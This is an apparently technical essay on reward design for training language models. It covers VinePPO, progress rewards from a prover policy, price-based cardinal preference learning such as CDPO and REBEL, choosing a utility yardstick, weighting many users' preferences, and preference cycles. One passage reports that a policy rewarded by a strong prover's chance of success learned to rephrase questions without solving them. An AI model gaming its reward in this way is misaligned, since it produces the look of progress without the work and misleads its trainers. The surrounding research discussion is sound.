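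VinePPO is a variant of proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common actor-critic method. In place of the critic, VinePPO feeds the unfinished answer back to the current policy, has it complete the answer K times, and uses the average reward of these rollouts as its estimate of V. When only the final answer earns a reward, the advantage of a reasoning step is then

A(step) = V(text after the step) - V(text before the step)

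If three of nine rollouts reach the right answer when started just before a step, and six of nine do when started just after it, the step earns 6/9 - 3/9 = 0.33. The extra rollouts are only for estimating V, and the policy doesn't train on them directly.

An estimate from nine rollouts is noisy. When the chance of success is about 50%, each estimate has a standard deviation of 0.17, and the difference between two estimates has a standard deviation of 0.24. If a step raises the chance of success by 10 percentage points, the estimated difference therefore has the right sign only about two-thirds of the time. But the estimate is unbiased, so the errors average out over training. In tests with K = 1, 3 and 9 rollouts, the trained model was more accurate with larger K, but small values already worked well.

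Kazemnejad and colleagues trained two models, with 1.1 billion and 7 billion parameters, on two sets of mathematics problems. VinePPO reached higher accuracy than PPO, GRPO and RLOO. Generating the rollouts made each training step up to five times slower for the small model and up to twice as slow for the large one. VinePPO still matched PPO's best accuracy in a third of the time with the small model and about two-thirds of the time with the large one, because it needed far fewer steps.

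They also examined why PPO's critic did worse, using 256 rollouts per state to closely approximate the true value. The critic did well by the usual measure, explaining 70% to 90% of the variance in rewards. Yet when used to pick the best of five possible next steps from the same state, it did little better than chance for most of the training. This resembles the coffee problem. A critic can explain much of the variance by predicting higher rewards for easier problems, but that doesn't help with choosing between two steps in the same problem. A builder who wants to use a critic should therefore test whether it ranks alternatives correctly, as well as whether it predicts totals.

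Rollouts take a lot of compute for long tasks. A negotiation with eight emails has eight states to evaluate, counting the start, so running nine rollouts from each (K = 9) adds 72 simulated negotiations. Restarts may also be inexact. The survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) warns that feeding text back in can differ from resuming the model's original internal state, and recommends measuring how much identical restarts vary. The problem is worse for the assistant, because feeding the text back in does not unsend an email or return a payment. If the policy never succeeds, every rollout gets a reward of zero, so every step's reward is also zero.

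Some later work tries to fix the critic. *TPPO* (2026) aims to improve how PPO learns its value function without extra supervision or rollouts.

### Rewarding progress

VinePPO measures each step by how well the current policy can continue from it. In *Rewarding Progress*, Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) argue for using a different policy, which they call the prover. The reward for a step is the change it makes in the prover's chance of reaching the right answer. They train a model to predict this change, so they don't need new rollouts for every step during training.

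Rewarding the change has an advantage over rewarding the chance of success itself. Imagine a step that lowers the chance from 60% to 55%, and a step in another attempt that raises it from 30% to 50%. By the chance of success, the harmful step looks better, because it started from a better position. By the change, it gets -0.05 and the helpful step gets +0.20. Since a promising position is still worth something, Setlur and colleagues combine the two. The effective reward for action a in state s is

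Q(s, a) + α A′(s, a)

where Q is the current policy's chance of success after the step, A′ is the change in the prover's chance, and α sets the weight of the progress reward.

If the prover were the current policy, the progress reward would add nothing. A′ would be Q - V, and the sum would be (1 + α)Q - αV. V is only a baseline, so the sum would have the same average effect as the ordinary reward times 1 + α.

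A useful prover must be able to tell the policy's steps apart. One that solves every problem from anywhere sees no difference between a good step and a useless one, and one that never solves anything has the same trouble. Setlur and colleagues build provers of varying strength by letting a policy make K attempts and keeping the best. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, at least one of K succeeds with probability 1 - (1 - p)^K. For a step that raises p from 0.1 to 0.2, this gives:

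| Attempts (K) | Chance before the step | Chance after the step | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.34 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| 32 | 0.97 | 0.999 | 0.03 |

K = 4 also worked better than 2 or 32 in their experiments on searching for answers with a 2-billion-parameter model. A prover can be weaker than the policy it helps. When they trained models with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters, the original 2-billion-parameter model was the best prover for both.

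Earlier methods that scored steps automatically had improved accuracy by only 1% to 2% over rewarding the final answer. Setlur and colleagues report that reinforcement learning with progress rewards improved accuracy by more than 6% and needed five to six times fewer samples. The same kind of reward improved accuracy by more than 8% when used to guide a search through possible solutions. The choice of reward mattered as much as the choice of prover. When they rewarded steps by a strong prover's chance of success instead of the change in that chance, the policy learned to rephrase the question without solving it.

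Progress rewards look like potential-based shaping, with the prover's chance of success as the potential, but they lack its guarantee. If training also credited each step with the progress of all later steps, the intermediate changes would cancel and leave the final result minus a baseline, so the average update would be the ordinary one times 1 + α. Progress rewards make a difference only because each step gets credit for just its own progress. As a result, they can favor the worse step when the prover's abilities differ from the policy's. With α = 1, suppose the policy succeeds 90% of the time after step A and 50% after step B, while the prover succeeds 10% of the time after A and 70% after B. The policy should choose A, but B earns 0.2 more. Setlur and colleagues therefore require a prover whose chances of success vary across the policy's steps and don't conflict too much with the policy's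 own chances.

Both methods have so far proved useful on mathematics problems, where a program can check the final answer. In a supplier negotiation, someone would first have to define success, and every rollout would be run against a simulated supplier.

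## Expressing differences in a common unit

An overseer can choose between two actions by knowing only which is better. Training also involves tradeoffs between different decisions, and settling those requires knowing how much each decision matters. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) illustrates this with two language models that answer the same three prompts. Model B answers two of them better because of its spelling and style, and each improvement is worth 0.2. Model A answers the third better because it avoids a critical medical error, which is worth 100. B wins two of the three prompts, but A is better overall by 100 - 0.2 - 0.2 = 99.6.

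Feedback is ordinal if it gives only the order of two options, and cardinal if it also gives the size of the difference. Whitfill and Slocum prove that no algorithm can find the best model from ordinal feedback alone, however much there is, if it must work for every developer preference and every set of models that training could produce. They assume that the developer's preferences among whole models satisfy the four von Neumann-Morgenstern conditions, and that each comparison is between two answers to the same prompt.

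The proof needs only two models and two prompts. Model A gives the better answer to one prompt, and model B gives the better answer to the other. Two developers agree about which answer is better on each prompt but disagree about which prompt matters more, so one prefers A overall and the other prefers B. Their labels are identical, so any algorithm that chooses a model from the labels chooses the same one for both, and one developer gets the model they like less. More labels wouldn't help, because the developers would agree on those too.

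Ordinal feedback is still enough when one model answers every prompt better. To see whether trade-offs between prompts arise in practice, Whitfill and Slocum tracked the loss on 100 validation examples during a run of direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method that trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. The average loss fell, but 27% of the examples ended with a higher loss than they started with. Some of that may be random fluctuation, but it is what we would expect if training makes some answers worse while improving others.

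### Inferring size from how often people choose

Builders who collect only comparisons usually infer the sizes with the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that people choose answer y over answer y′ with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^-(r(y) - r(y′)))

where r is the reward. Solving for the difference gives r(y) - r(y′) = ln( p / (1 - p) ), so the more often people choose y, the larger the inferred difference:

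| Share choosing y | Inferred difference |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 73% | 1 |
| 88% | 2 |
| 99% | 4.6 |
| 99.9% | 6.9 |

In practice, the model can't measure very large differences. A difference of 100 would require people to choose wrongly less than once in 10^43 comparisons. Suppose careless answers reverse 5% of even the clearest comparisons, as Christiano and colleagues assumed in their work on robots and Atari games. A builder who ignores this carelessness will never infer a difference above ln(0.95 / 0.05) ≈ 2.9.

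Whitfill and Slocum point out that an obvious typo and a dangerous medical error can look equally large, because almost everyone chooses the corrected answer in both cases. How often people choose an answer shows how easily they can tell that it is better, not how much better it is.

They also object, less convincingly, that real datasets usually contain one comparison per pair of answers, so there is no frequency to observe. *ResponseRank* (2025) argues that standard choice models learn the strength of preferences implicitly, partly because of biases in how they generalise. For instance, a network can pool many similar pairs to estimate how often people choose the polite answer over the rude one. But pooling recovers only the frequency, so it doesn't help to distinguish the typo from the medical error.

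Bradley-Terry also fits language models' choices poorly. If a judge chooses A over B 70% of the time and B over C 80% of the time, Bradley-Terry implies that it chooses A over C at least 80% of the time. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) tested this condition and rejected it in nearly all cases. A builder who uses a language model as the overseer therefore has less reason to trust the sizes of the differences that Bradley-Terry infers.

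### Choices between gambles

The impossibility theorem covers comparisons between answers to the same prompt. Choices between gambles can reveal the sizes of differences in utility, as in von Neumann and Morgenstern's construction. Suppose a developer would rather have a 1% chance of correcting the medical error than correct the typo for certain. The error then matters to the developer more than 100 times as much as the typo, although they have only said which of two options is better. The gamble has to involve both prompts, because the two developers in the proof agree even about gambles between answers to a single prompt.

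Christiano suggests making a dollar one of the options in every such choice. The overseer asks what chance of replacing action b with action a is worth as much as adding a dollar to the user's bank account, and the comparison C(a, b) is the inverse of that chance. If a one-in-10,000 chance of phoning the supplier instead of paying a fraudster is worth a dollar, then C is 10,000. For the envelopes, the overseer can instead ask what chance of a dollar is worth as much as getting the better box. If the answer is 1%, C is 0.01.

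This question also works even though money has diminishing value. A firm with $12,000 in the bank can't offer more than $12,000 to avoid a loss, even if losing $10,000 would hurt it 20,000 times as much as losing one dollar. If the owner is asked about chances instead, they can give an answer that corresponds to 20,000.

People find such questions hard, however. Allais's tickets show that their choices between gambles may not fit any set of utilities, and few owners have a feel for the difference between a chance of 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 20,000. Language models may have similar trouble. A LessWrong post, *llms choose the safer gamble yet price the riskier one*, reports a conflict between the gambles models choose and the prices they give, though its author calls the work in progress.

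### Asking people for a price

It is simpler to ask how much someone would pay for the better option, which economists call their willingness to pay. Whitfill and Slocum hired five labellers and collected more than 25,000 judgments on conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, and from a dataset published by the AI developer Anthropic. The labellers ranked two answers and entered the most they would happily pay to get the better one instead of the worse one. For part of the data, they instead rated each improvement relative to a reference improvement worth 1.

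Giving a price reportedly took roughly 6% to 10% longer than giving only a ranking. One high price was 6.34, for a proper explanation of data structures instead of the spreadsheet error "#NAME?". One low price was 0.13, for a somewhat more formal definition of "nuclear family". A ranking would record each of these preferences as one win.

The payments were hypothetical. Whitfill and Slocum cite earlier research in which real and hypothetical payments didn't differ greatly, but that research wasn't about chatbot answers. Several people labelled a small set of examples, and their agreement was only about 67%.

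To test whether the prices contained useful information, they trained one model on the prices and another on the rankings, then compared each model's implied differences with the prices for new pairs. The model trained on prices had 55.92% lower squared error. This shows that people's prices follow patterns a model can learn and that rankings don't fully convey. But the test favours that model, since prices were also the standard of accuracy. It also can't show whether a labeller who paid ten times as much cared ten times as much.

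Another of their checks is less convincing. They argue that under Bradley-Terry the prices should follow a logistic distribution, and find that the actual distribution has a sharper peak and thinner tails. But Bradley-Terry is only an assumption about the noise in choices between two given answers, so it doesn't imply anything about how the differences vary between pairs of answers.

A price may also depend on how well the labeller understands the choice. *Measuring Choice Difficulty* (2026) shows that, when preferences are fixed, the payment people would need to switch options measures their understanding. Suppose a labeller thinks there is a 60% chance that one answer is $100 better and a 40% chance that it is $100 worse. The labeller should then pay 0.6 × $100 - 0.4 × $100 = $20 for that answer. That estimate is correct given what the labeller knows, but someone with medical training might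 pay the full $100. Prices from people without that training could therefore undervalue the corrections that matter most.

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) warns that people may answer questions on which they have no attitude, and that such answers carry no information about their values. Genuine preferences tend to stay the same over time and when the question is reworded, so a builder could test for them by asking the same labellers some of the price questions again a week later, in different words.

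### Training on the size of the difference

With prices, learning a reward becomes a regression problem. If w is the price of moving from answer y to answer y′, Whitfill and Slocum choose the reward function r that minimises the sum of

( r(x, y′) - r(x, y) - w )²

and then train the policy to maximise the average of r. They prove that this always selects the best available model if the data cover every prompt and every pair of answers. The proof assumes that the prices are accurate and that every extra dollar is worth the same, which is doubtful for the firm with $12,000 in the bank.

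They also give a version without a separate reward model. DPO treats β log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) as the policy's implicit reward for an answer, where π_ref is the policy before training and β is a positive constant. Let h be the implicit reward of the better answer minus that of the worse one. DPO and the new method, cardinal direct preference optimisation (CDPO), then minimise different losses:

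DPO: -log( 1 / (1 + e^-h) )
CDPO: ( h - w )²

At the start of training h is 0. The slope of the DPO loss is then -1/2 for every pair, whatever the stakes, while the slope of the CDPO loss is -2w. CDPO therefore pushes 500 times as hard to correct the medical error worth 100 as it does to correct a typo worth 0.2. (Slopes that differ this much can destabilise training, so a builder may have to rescale them.)

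Gao, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *REBEL*, use the same kind of regression for reinforcement learning. In each round, the current policy π_t writes one answer y, and a second answer y′ comes from the same policy or from a fixed dataset. The algorithm then looks for a new policy π that makes this equation as nearly true as possible:

(1/η) × [ log( π(y | x) / π_t(y | x) ) - log( π(y′ | x) / π_t(y′ | x) ) ] = r(x, y) - r(x, y′)

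The equation comes from the policy that best balances a high reward against a penalty for large changes to the old policy. This ideal policy multiplies the old probability of each answer by e^(ηr), then divides by Z(x) so that the probabilities sum to 1. Z(x) is hard to compute because it depends on every possible answer. But it is the same for all answers to one prompt, so it cancels when the algorithm subtracts the equation for one answer from the equation for another.

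REBEL uses the second answer as the reference action and trains the policy directly on the difference in reward. If η = 0.1 and one answer is worth $2 more than the other, the log-odds of choosing it over the other should rise by 0.2. If the two answers were equally likely before, the better one should now have a 55% chance of being chosen over the other.

Gao and colleagues report that REBEL matched or outperformed PPO in language modelling and image generation, and that it was simpler because it needs no critic. But a regression can only be as good as the differences it learns from, and their experiments mostly took these from a reward model learned from preferences. Whitfill and Slocum describe their own procedure as the same regression, except that people supply the sizes of the differences directly instead of a Bradley-Terry model inferring them.

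### Whether prices produced better models

In their first experiment, Whitfill and Slocum kept the choice small enough for labellers to judge whole models. The two models differed on only three prompts, and training could only adjust the mixture between them. In 401 trials, CDPO gave more weight to the model that labellers preferred overall 90.3% of the time, compared with 83.3% for DPO. The two methods disagreed in 48 trials, of which CDPO was right in 44 and DPO in 16. These counts overlap because both methods counted as right when the labeller had no preference.

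The second experiment used a reward model in place of people, so the true size of every difference was known. CDPO was trained on these sizes, while DPO was trained only on the signs of the differences. The CDPO model received 50% more reward on average, and it did better after 2,000 training steps than the DPO model after more than 14,000. The advantage was greatest for pairs with large differences. This is the clearest evidence that using sizes helps, but the labels had no noise and came from the same reward model that scored the results.

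For the third experiment, they trained a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters on the human prices:

| Measure | DPO | CDPO |
|---|---|---|
| Favours the answer people preferred | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Same, weighted by price | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Same, weighted by importance as judged by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Same, only differences of substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Same, only differences of style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
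| Wins against GPT-4 on the Arena-Hard benchmark | 3.8% | 5.9% |

Consistent with the theory, CDPO did better on important answers and worse on style, but didn't get noticeably more answers right. The evidence is still thin. Most of the gains are 2 to 4 percentage points, the paper gives no margins of error for them, and several scores are below the 50% expected from guessing. The results also depend heavily on β. Reducing it from 0.1 to 0.01 raised CDPO's price-weighted score from 56.7% to 75.6% and lowered DPO's from 52.8% to 47.2%.

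### Related evidence from 2026

No one seems to have repeated the willingness-to-pay study yet. The closest independent support comes from Viano, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information*, who used the gap g between the ratings of two answers. One of their methods minimises

-log( 1 / (1 + e^-h) ) + ( g - h )² / (2V)

where V is the variance of the noise in the rating gaps. The left-hand term is the DPO loss, and the other is the CDPO loss with a rating gap instead of a price. In tests on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, this method and a related one outperformed methods that used only rankings. They also outperformed a method that used only rating gaps, so a builder who collects prices should probably keep the plain comparisons in the loss as well.

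Viano and colleagues also explain in theory why knowing the sizes of rating gaps helps. The known guarantees for methods that use only rankings get exponentially worse as the range of rewards grows. For DPO, the bound on the number of comparisons needed includes the factor e^(4R), where R is the largest reward. At R = 5, this factor is about 485 million. Using accurate rating gaps removes this exponential factor, and the guarantee still holds with some noise in the gaps. These are worst-case bounds, so DPO usually needs far less data than they suggest.

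Another option is to ask people for grades such as "slightly better" and "significantly better". *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (2026) notes that people find this easier than giving numbers, and that many datasets already contain such grades. The builder then has to decide how far apart the grades are. According to *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), the developers of Llama 2 tried margins of 3, 2, 1 and 0 for four grades, and those of HelpSteer2 multiplied the loss by 3, 2 or 1. Afsharrad and colleagues instead learn the boundaries between grades from the data. Their models predicted the grade to within one level about 85% of the time.

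Learned boundaries are less arbitrary than margins set by hand, but they don't provide a common unit. The top grade has no upper limit, so a $100 mistake and a $10,000 mistake may both count as "significantly" worse. If labellers judge each answer only by the standards of its prompt, they may also use the same grade for an obvious typo as for a dangerous error.

However, *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* (2026), a survey that has not been peer reviewed, found that scores added little to plain rankings in HelpSteer3, a dataset of rankings, scores and written comments. The rankings already held most of the information needed to recover the labellers' combined preference. This finding is relevant to learning which of two answers people prefer, but it has little bearing on conflicts between prompts, where even perfectly accurate rankings are not enough.

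Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) make a more serious criticism of prices from language models in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*. They described a customer's preferences to six models and asked for prices in two ways. In some questions, they asked for the most the customer would pay for one flight, apartment or hotel room. In others, they described two offers with their listed prices and asked how much one price would have to change to make the customer indifferent between them.

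The two methods must agree if the answers all reflect the same set of utilities. Suppose a model estimates that the customer would pay at most $200 for one room and $260 for another, and both cost $150. The second offer is then $60 better, so its price would have to rise by $60 to make the offers equally good. If the model gives $25 when asked directly, at least one answer is wrong. Ford and colleagues compared averages over repeated questions, so that random variation wouldn't count as disagreement, and found large inconsistencies in all three domains.

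The disagreement was greatest between the two types of question. An overseer that uses a language model should therefore use only one type, preferably the direct question about the difference, since the reward is based on that difference. Consistent answers could still be wrong about the customer, and Ford and colleagues didn't test for this.

### Choosing a yardstick

A dollar is one possible yardstick, the good in which the overseer expresses differences in utility. Written out, the comparison is

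C(a, b) = ( u(a) - u(b) ) / u(yardstick)

If the overseer knows the owner's utilities, changing the unit only rescales every comparison by the same factor. But if the overseer is unsure what the owner cares about, the unit may be worth more under some possible preferences than under others, so the choice of unit can change which action is better.

Suppose the assistant can send a supplier a curt demand for a discount (action a) or a friendly reply (action b). The overseer thinks the owner is equally likely to care mostly about profit or mostly about good relations. An owner who cares about profit values a dollar at 1 unit of utility and prefers the demand by 10 units. One who cares about relations values a dollar at only 0.01 units and prefers the friendly reply by 1 unit. Averaging C(a, b) over the two cases gives:

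| Yardstick | If profit matters most | If relations matter most | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A dollar (worth 1 or 0.01 units) | +10 | -100 | -45 |
| A stable unit (worth 1 in both cases) | +10 | -1 | +4.5 |
| A minute of the owner's time (worth 0.5 in both) | +20 | -2 | +9 |
| A dollar plus a minute (worth 1.5 or 0.51) | +6.7 | -2.0 | +2.4 |

The friendly reply scores higher only when differences are measured in dollars. A dollar is worth so little to an owner who cares about relations that it takes $100 to make up for a loss of 1 unit, so that case gets 100 times the weight it would have with a stable unit.

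Even an unlikely case can dominate the average in this way. If there is a 1% chance that a dollar is worth only 0.0001 units, and the other numbers stay the same, the average in dollars is 0.99 × 10 - 0.01 × 10,000 = -90.1, so the assistant would act almost entirely on preferences its owner probably doesn't have.

Christiano recommends a yardstick whose value is fairly stable across the possible cases, such as a basket of a minute of the user's time and 0.1% of a day's income. He hopes that many different yardsticks will lead to sensible behaviour, and regards large disagreements between them as a sign that the builder needs to think again. In the example, measuring in dollars gives the reward the right sign as long as a dollar is worth more than 0.1 units to an owner who cares about relations. A builder can check for problems by calculating important rewards in two or three yardsticks and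 seeing whether any change sign.

One commenter on Christiano's proposal remained worried that any yardstick gives too much weight to values that rate the yardstick low and other outcomes high. A basket makes this less likely but can't rule it out, since an owner might care little about both money and time.

The stable unit in the table also rests on the assumption that a unit of utility for one owner equals a unit for the other. No observation of either owner could show this, because the size of a unit of utility is arbitrary. The overseer has to decide how to weigh the two cases, and one way to do that is to choose a yardstick.

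### Giving each set of values the same spread

Owen Cotton-Barratt, William MacAskill and Toby Ord, philosophers who study how to act under moral uncertainty, have proposed a different solution, variance normalisation. For each set of values, one calculates the utilities of a broad range of options and divides them by their standard deviation, so that the utilities have the same spread under every set of values. One then averages the utilities, weighting each set of values by how likely it is to be right. The result doesn't depend on the value of a dollar, and multiplying all of one owner's utilities by 100 doesn't change it, because the standard deviation grows by the same factor.

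Suppose that over the assistant's usual decisions, the standard deviation is 5 units if profit matters most and 2 units if relations do. Demanding a discount is then better by 10/5 = 2 in the first case and worse by 1/2 = 0.5 in the second, for an average of +0.75.

The result depends on which options go into the calculation. If the overseer used only the two replies to the supplier, the standard deviations would be 5 and 0.5, and the normalised differences would be +2 and -2. The same would happen with any two options on which the owners disagree, so the overseer would ignore the size of the original differences and follow the more likely set of values. The overseer therefore has to normalise over many decisions at once. Adding options that the assistant will never choose can still shift the weights, and an owner who really cares less about everything gets the same influence as one who cares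 a great deal.

### Whose interests count for how much

Serving several users raises the same problem, with real people in place of possible owners. Suppose the builder has 1,000 customers and the network has room to learn only one of two accents better. A hundred wealthy customers speak with one accent and would pay $50 each to have it improved, or $5,000 in total. The other 900 speak with the second accent and would pay $4 each, or $3,600. Improving the first accent is worth more in dollars, but if either improvement would save each customer with that accent ten minutes, improving the second saves more time, 9,000 minutes compared with 1,000.

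Economists have long disagreed about whether comparing utility between people makes sense. Kenneth Arrow rejected such comparisons in 1951, while later work often assumed they were possible. *Interpersonally Comparable Utility* (2026) tries to establish when they are justified, using a kind of symmetry in people's preferences called a "virtual numeraire". A builder who trains one network for many customers can't wait for economists to agree, because any shared reward weighs the customers' interests in some way.

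Whitfill and Slocum suggest dividing each labeller's prices by that labeller's standard deviation, which is variance normalisation. They justify this with a theorem that multiplying a reward by a positive constant doesn't change which model is best. But the theorem applies only when the whole reward is multiplied by the same constant. Dividing different people's prices by different constants before combining them changes how much weight each person gets. This is reasonable if all the labellers are trying to report the developer's preferences, as in their study, and differ only in how they use the money scale. If they are reporting their own interests, it hides that some have more at stake than others.

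The Bradley-Terry model also uses an implicit unit, because it measures differences in utility relative to the noise in people's choices. If two customers care equally about a discount but one answers more erratically, the model infers a smaller difference for that customer. Averaging the inferred rewards then gives the erratic customer less weight.

Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, study what happens when builders ignore such differences and pool everyone's comparisons. They prove that, under mild conditions, a weighted sum of the users' rewards (plus a constant) is the only way of combining them that always gives a definite ranking. Comparisons don't reveal anyone's zero point, so the ranking must stay the same if we add 10 to one user's rewards. Under a rule such as "help whoever is worst off", the ranking can change, because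 adding 10 can change who is worst off. The researchers have no reason to favour anyone, so they take the plain average.

DPO doesn't maximise this average. It ranks answers by how often a random person prefers them to a random alternative, a rule known as the Borda count. Shirali and colleagues illustrate the difference with three equally common types of reader who want a summary:

| Length | Reader who likes long summaries | Reader who likes short ones | Reader who slightly prefers medium | Average |
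|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1.33 |
| Medium | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Long | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1.33 |

Medium has the lowest average, but under Bradley-Terry it wins 50.3% of comparisons with either of the others, so DPO favours it. It leads by 0.3 points because many mild preferences outweigh a few strong ones. The ranking can also depend on which alternatives the builder includes. In another example, raising the share of a third answer from 2% to 4% of the data reverses DPO's ranking of the other two.

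Shirali and colleagues prove that nobody can recover the ranking by average reward from anonymous comparisons, even with unlimited data. Knowing which comparisons came from the same person helps, and even two from each person allow a partial correction. A builder with many customers should therefore record who made each comparison and decide openly how much weight each customer gets.

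## Handling preferences that contradict each other

An overseer's comparisons can contradict each other even when they are all in the same unit. Suppose the firm needs a supplier of printer paper, and the overseer judges A better than B by $1, B better than C by $2, and C better than A by $3. Every supplier loses to another, so there is no best one for the assistant to learn to pick. What the builder should do depends on the cause. The overseer may have made a mistake, may have changed their mind between questions, or may really have circular preferences. The answers may also have come from several people, each of whom is consistent.

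### Telling the causes apart

A careless judge produces cycles by accident. Suppose someone prefers A to B, B to C and A to C, but gives the wrong answer 10% of the time. Their three answers form a cycle 9% of the time. If they answer each question five times and the builder takes the majority answer, the rate of cycles falls below 1%.

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) treats cycles largely as errors of this kind. It keeps a Bradley-Terry model, which gives each answer a single score, and corrects or down-weights labels whose cycles conflict with a reward model that people have checked. Its mix of human and machine labelling reached 93% agreement on objective questions and 84% on subjective ones, compared with 81% and 76% for people alone. These results don't show that every cycle it removed was a mistake.

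Some preference cycles persist when people face the same choices repeatedly. In 1969 the psychologist Amos Tversky offered people pairs of gambles from a set of five. The prize fell from $5.00 to $4.00 in steps of 25 cents, while the chance of winning rose from 7/24 to 11/24. Between neighbouring gambles, participants tended to choose the larger prize because the chances looked about the same. Between the first and last gambles, they chose the better chance of winning. Tversky had selected eight of eighteen participants because a preliminary test suggested they might choose this way, so his experiment shows that such cycles exist but not how common they are.

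Language models' preferences also form cycles. *ELSPR* (2025) cites evidence that even models like GPT-4 contradict themselves significantly when they judge pairs of answers, and that trying six different prompts helped little. But counting cycles can overstate the inconsistency. Suppose a judge always prefers A to B and B to C. If it prefers A to C 49% of the time, which is nearly a tie, that counts as a cycle just as it would if it never preferred A to C. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) therefore also measures how far each set of three judgments departs from a consistent order.

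Pooling people's preferences can produce a cycle even when each person's ranking is consistent. This is called the Condorcet paradox. Suppose one customer ranks three suppliers A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three customers prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A.

Criteria can be treated as voters. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) did this with measures such as accuracy, running time and output length, each voting on which of two language models was better, and found cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects of a knowledge test. It searched every set of three out of six measures and counted a subject if any set produced a cycle. The result shows that such cycles are easy to find, but not that a typical comparison belongs to one.

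Judgments also change over time. If the owner compares A with B in January and C with A in March, the answers may reflect different preferences. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues asked people which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney. Their analysis covers 404 people who completed three to five sessions over up to two weeks. Each session had 60 comparisons, including the same six, which appeared twice in every session.

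On average, participants changed their answers to the repeated questions 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the question, and more often when they found the choice difficult. Neural networks trained on each participant's own choices made errors 16 percentage points more often for the least stable group than for the most stable group. For three of the four training sessions, those errors also increased in later sessions.

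Some participants relied on fewer features of the patients as time went on. They may have worked out what mattered to them, in which case the later answers are the better guide, or they may have been tired. Keswani and colleagues argue that choices alone aren't enough to tell which, and suggest asking people for their reasons. Tiredness can also affect experts. *Aggregation*, a chapter of a Stanford textbook, gives the example of doctors whose prescriptions change as they tire during the day.

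| Cause | What the builder sees on asking again |
|---|---|
| Noise | Answers vary within a session, and the cycle fades as the builder averages them |
| A real cycle in one judge | The same person gives the same cycle again |
| Pooling | Each person's answers are consistent, and only the majority has a cycle |
| Change over time | Answers agree within a session but differ between sessions |

### Why a cycle leaves no utility function

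If the comparison function is a difference in utility, C(a, b) = u(a) - u(b), then adding the comparisons around any loop gives zero, because each utility appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign:

C(A, B) + C(B, C) + C(C, A) = u(A) - u(B) + u(B) - u(C) + u(C) - u(A) = 0

For the paper suppliers, the sum is $1 + $2 + $3 = $6, so no assignment of utilities fits. Preferences without a cycle can also fail this requirement. If A beats B by $1, B beats C by $2 and A beats C by $10, the order is consistent, but the sum is $1 + $2 - $10 = -$7, so no utility function has these differences.

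This also shows that pooling people need not produce cycles. If every customer has a utility function and the overseer adds up their differences in a common unit, the total is itself a difference between two sums, so it can't go round in a circle. Suppose the three customers value the suppliers as follows, in dollars:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First customer | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| Second customer | 0 | 2 | 1 |
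| Third customer | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 11 | 3 | 3 |

The majority still prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, but A is worth $8 more in total than either B or C. The cycle came from counting votes, which ignores how much each customer cares. A builder who has prices and has decided how much weight to give each customer can train on the totals. The builder needs another method when only votes are available, or when one judge's own comparisons are inconsistent.

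In the 1980s the decision theorist Peter Fishburn developed a theory for such comparisons, called skew-symmetric bilinear utility. It has no utility function for single outcomes. Instead, a function φ(a, b) states how strongly a person prefers a to b, with φ(a, b) = -φ(b, a), the same condition that C satisfies. To compare two gambles p and q, one averages φ over independent draws from both:

φ(p, q) = sum over a and b of p(a) q(b) φ(a, b)

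If φ(a, b) equals u(a) - u(b), this is the difference in expected utility, and Fishburn's theory reduces to von Neumann and Morgenstern's. In general, Fishburn's theory drops transitivity and weakens independence.

It can even represent the choices in Allais's ticket problem, which no utility function could. Let φ be 40 for $2,400 over nothing, 1 for $2,500 over $2,400, and 45 for $2,500 over nothing. (A utility function would require 41 for the last.) Taking $2,400 for certain then beats the gamble with 33 tickets for $2,500, 66 for $2,400 and one for nothing, because 0.01 × 40 - 0.33 × 1 = +0.07. And 33 tickets for $2,500 beat 34 tickets for $2,400, because

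0.33 × 0.34 × 1 + 0.33 × 0.66 × 45 - 0.67 × 0.34 × 40 = +0.80

The standard objection to cyclic preferences is that others can exploit them. An owner who uses supplier B would pay up to $1 to switch to A, then up to $3 to switch to C, then up to $2 to switch back to B, and could end up $6 poorer with the original supplier. An owner who chooses once from the whole list avoids this loss, because it requires a series of exchanges. A builder should therefore not reward the assistant for each switch it makes.

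### Two copies of the agent

Christiano proposes to train on such comparisons by letting two copies of the agent compete. Both see the same situation. One proposes action a and earns C(a, b), and the other proposes b and earns C(b, a) = -C(a, b). The same network can play both sides, so the builder doesn't need a second learner. With REINFORCE, the two updates add up to

C(a, b) × [ ∇ log π(a | x) - ∇ log π(b | x) ]

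If action a is better than action b by $3, training raises a's log-probability and lowers b's three times as strongly as it would for a difference of $1. The gradient for each copy must treat the other copy's policy as fixed. A policy always scores 0 on average against itself, so changing both copies at once could not raise this average.

When C is a true difference in utility, the game reduces to ordinary maximisation. One copy earns u(a) - u(b), and it can't influence u(b), which acts as a baseline. Its average update is therefore the same as if it had earned u(a). Likewise, the other copy's average update is the same as if it had earned u(b), so both learn to choose the action with the highest utility. When C is not such a difference, there may be no best action. According to Christiano, if training settles, it settles at the minimax equilibrium, the mixture of actions that no rival action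 beats on average.

For the paper suppliers, the rewards in dollars are:

| | Against A | Against B | Against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | +1 | -3 |
| B | -1 | 0 | +2 |
| C | +3 | -2 | 0 |

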